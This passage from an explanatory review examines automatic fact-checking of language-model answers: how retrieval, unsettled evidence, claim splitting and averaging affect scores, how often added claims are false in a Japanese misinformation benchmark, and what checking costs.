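When the researchers replaced the small collections with about twenty million Wikipedia passages and full web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the program plan follow-up searches did not restore the lost accuracy. The model is small by current standards, and stronger models may misread evidence less often.

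### When no source mentions the detail

An added detail can be true even if no source the checker finds mentions it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's claims that their annotators had marked "not supported". In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In 7 others, Wikipedia didn't mention something the researchers thought it would have mentioned if it were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Such an omission is reasonable evidence against a starring role in a famous film, but weak evidence against a donation, or against a day of birth that a short biography leaves out.

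Automatic checkers have the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues report that checkers that read short search results often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test with small collections, the checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though it already had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model gave no definite verdict. In the other 18, it gave one, but validation rules overturned it.

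A benchmark can reduce this problem with a third label and a rule for combining verdicts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave each claim to three professional annotators. If one found evidence that supported or refuted the claim and the others found nothing, they used the verdict backed by evidence. Under that rule, Arbore's job at *Românul* would count as supported even if only one annotator opened the newspaper's page.

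The benchmark's designers still have to decide how the third label affects a score. If they report unsettled details separately, they don't have to accept or reject them all.

### How splitting and averaging change the score

The more claims the program divides "10 March 1879" into, the higher the answer scores, even though the mistake is the same. If the program treats the date as a single claim, that claim is false and the answer scores 0. If it splits the date into "Einstein was born in 1879" and "Einstein was born on 10 March", only the first is true and the score is 0.5. If it also splits the day from the month, two of the three claims are true and the score is 0.67.

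Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElementCheck* that when language models split text into claims, they often make too many, change the meaning or drop context that the checker needs. Their program first maps which people, dates and things each sentence connects. If the connections are simple, as they probably would be in a sentence giving one person's date of birth, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately and rejects the sentence if the evidence refutes any of them. Across five language models, this method had the best average score of those they compared.

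Checking long sentences whole is also risky. *CREDENCE* (2026) finds that a checker may accept a whole claim when evidence supports two of its parts but contradicts a third. Splitting claims before checking them raised accuracy on all five of its benchmarks, by 25.8 points on dense scientific claims but only 0.2 points on simple ones. However, *CREDENCE* takes the majority verdict of the parts, so if it split Einstein's date into year, month and day, it would accept the date even though the day is wrong.

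An average score can also obscure an error in an answer that contains many trivial truths. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a model whose only claim is a wrong date can raise its score from 0 to 0.9 by adding nine safe statements, such as that Einstein was a physicist. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims alongside the score, but that doesn't show which claim was false.

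Failing an answer for any false claim keeps true claims from diluting the false one, but it also means that a single mistake by the checker can fail a true answer. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. An entirely true answer with 11 claims would then pass only about 57% of the time (0.95^11). For short answers, it may be better to check only the details that the reference lacks, usually one or two claims.

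### How often claims in models' answers are false

Niwa and colleagues provide some of the most useful recent figures on added material because they labelled whether each claim directly answered the question. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. A program split the 170 answers into claims, and annotators checked 1,913 of those claims against web pages from approved sources, such as government sites and newspapers.

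| Verdict | Direct answers | Supplementary claims | Irrelevant claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
| Not enough information | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Impossible to evaluate | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 |

Overall, the annotators refuted 13.1% of the claims and could not settle another 29.2%, nearly always because the pages found by the searches didn't resolve the claim.

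About two thirds of the claims were supplementary, and these were false about as often as direct answers. Of the claims they could settle, annotators refuted 21.6% of the supplementary ones and 21.9% of the direct answers. The supplementary claims give another estimate of t, the share of added details that are true. Annotators settled 797 of these claims and found 625 true, or 78%. t would be 55% if every unsettled claim were false and 85% if every one were true.

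If 78% of added claims are true, accepting all of them does less harm than rejecting all of them, unless accepting a false claim is more than about 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a true one. That threshold could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true. These claims are whole statements, such as one about whether a hospital may charge for treatment after a free ambulance ride, so the share that is true could differ for added days or middle names.

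The questions also came from topics on which misinformation was already spreading, which probably makes the rate higher than in ordinary use. *DeepFact* has a similar bias because it deliberately sampled important and risky claims. Excluding the altered claims, 27.0% of its test claims were unsupported. Neither figure comes from a random sample of users' conversations, which in practice only the companies that run the models can draw.

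Niwa and colleagues' checks cost about $7.50 per claim. Fully checking a typical answer in their data, which has about 11 claims, would cost $85, and checking one added date in each of 1,000 short answers would cost $7,500. DeepFact-Eval would check those 1,000 dates for about $1,160. Feng and colleagues' FactForm costs about $3.40 per thousand answers, but it doesn't search for details that the question didn't ask about.
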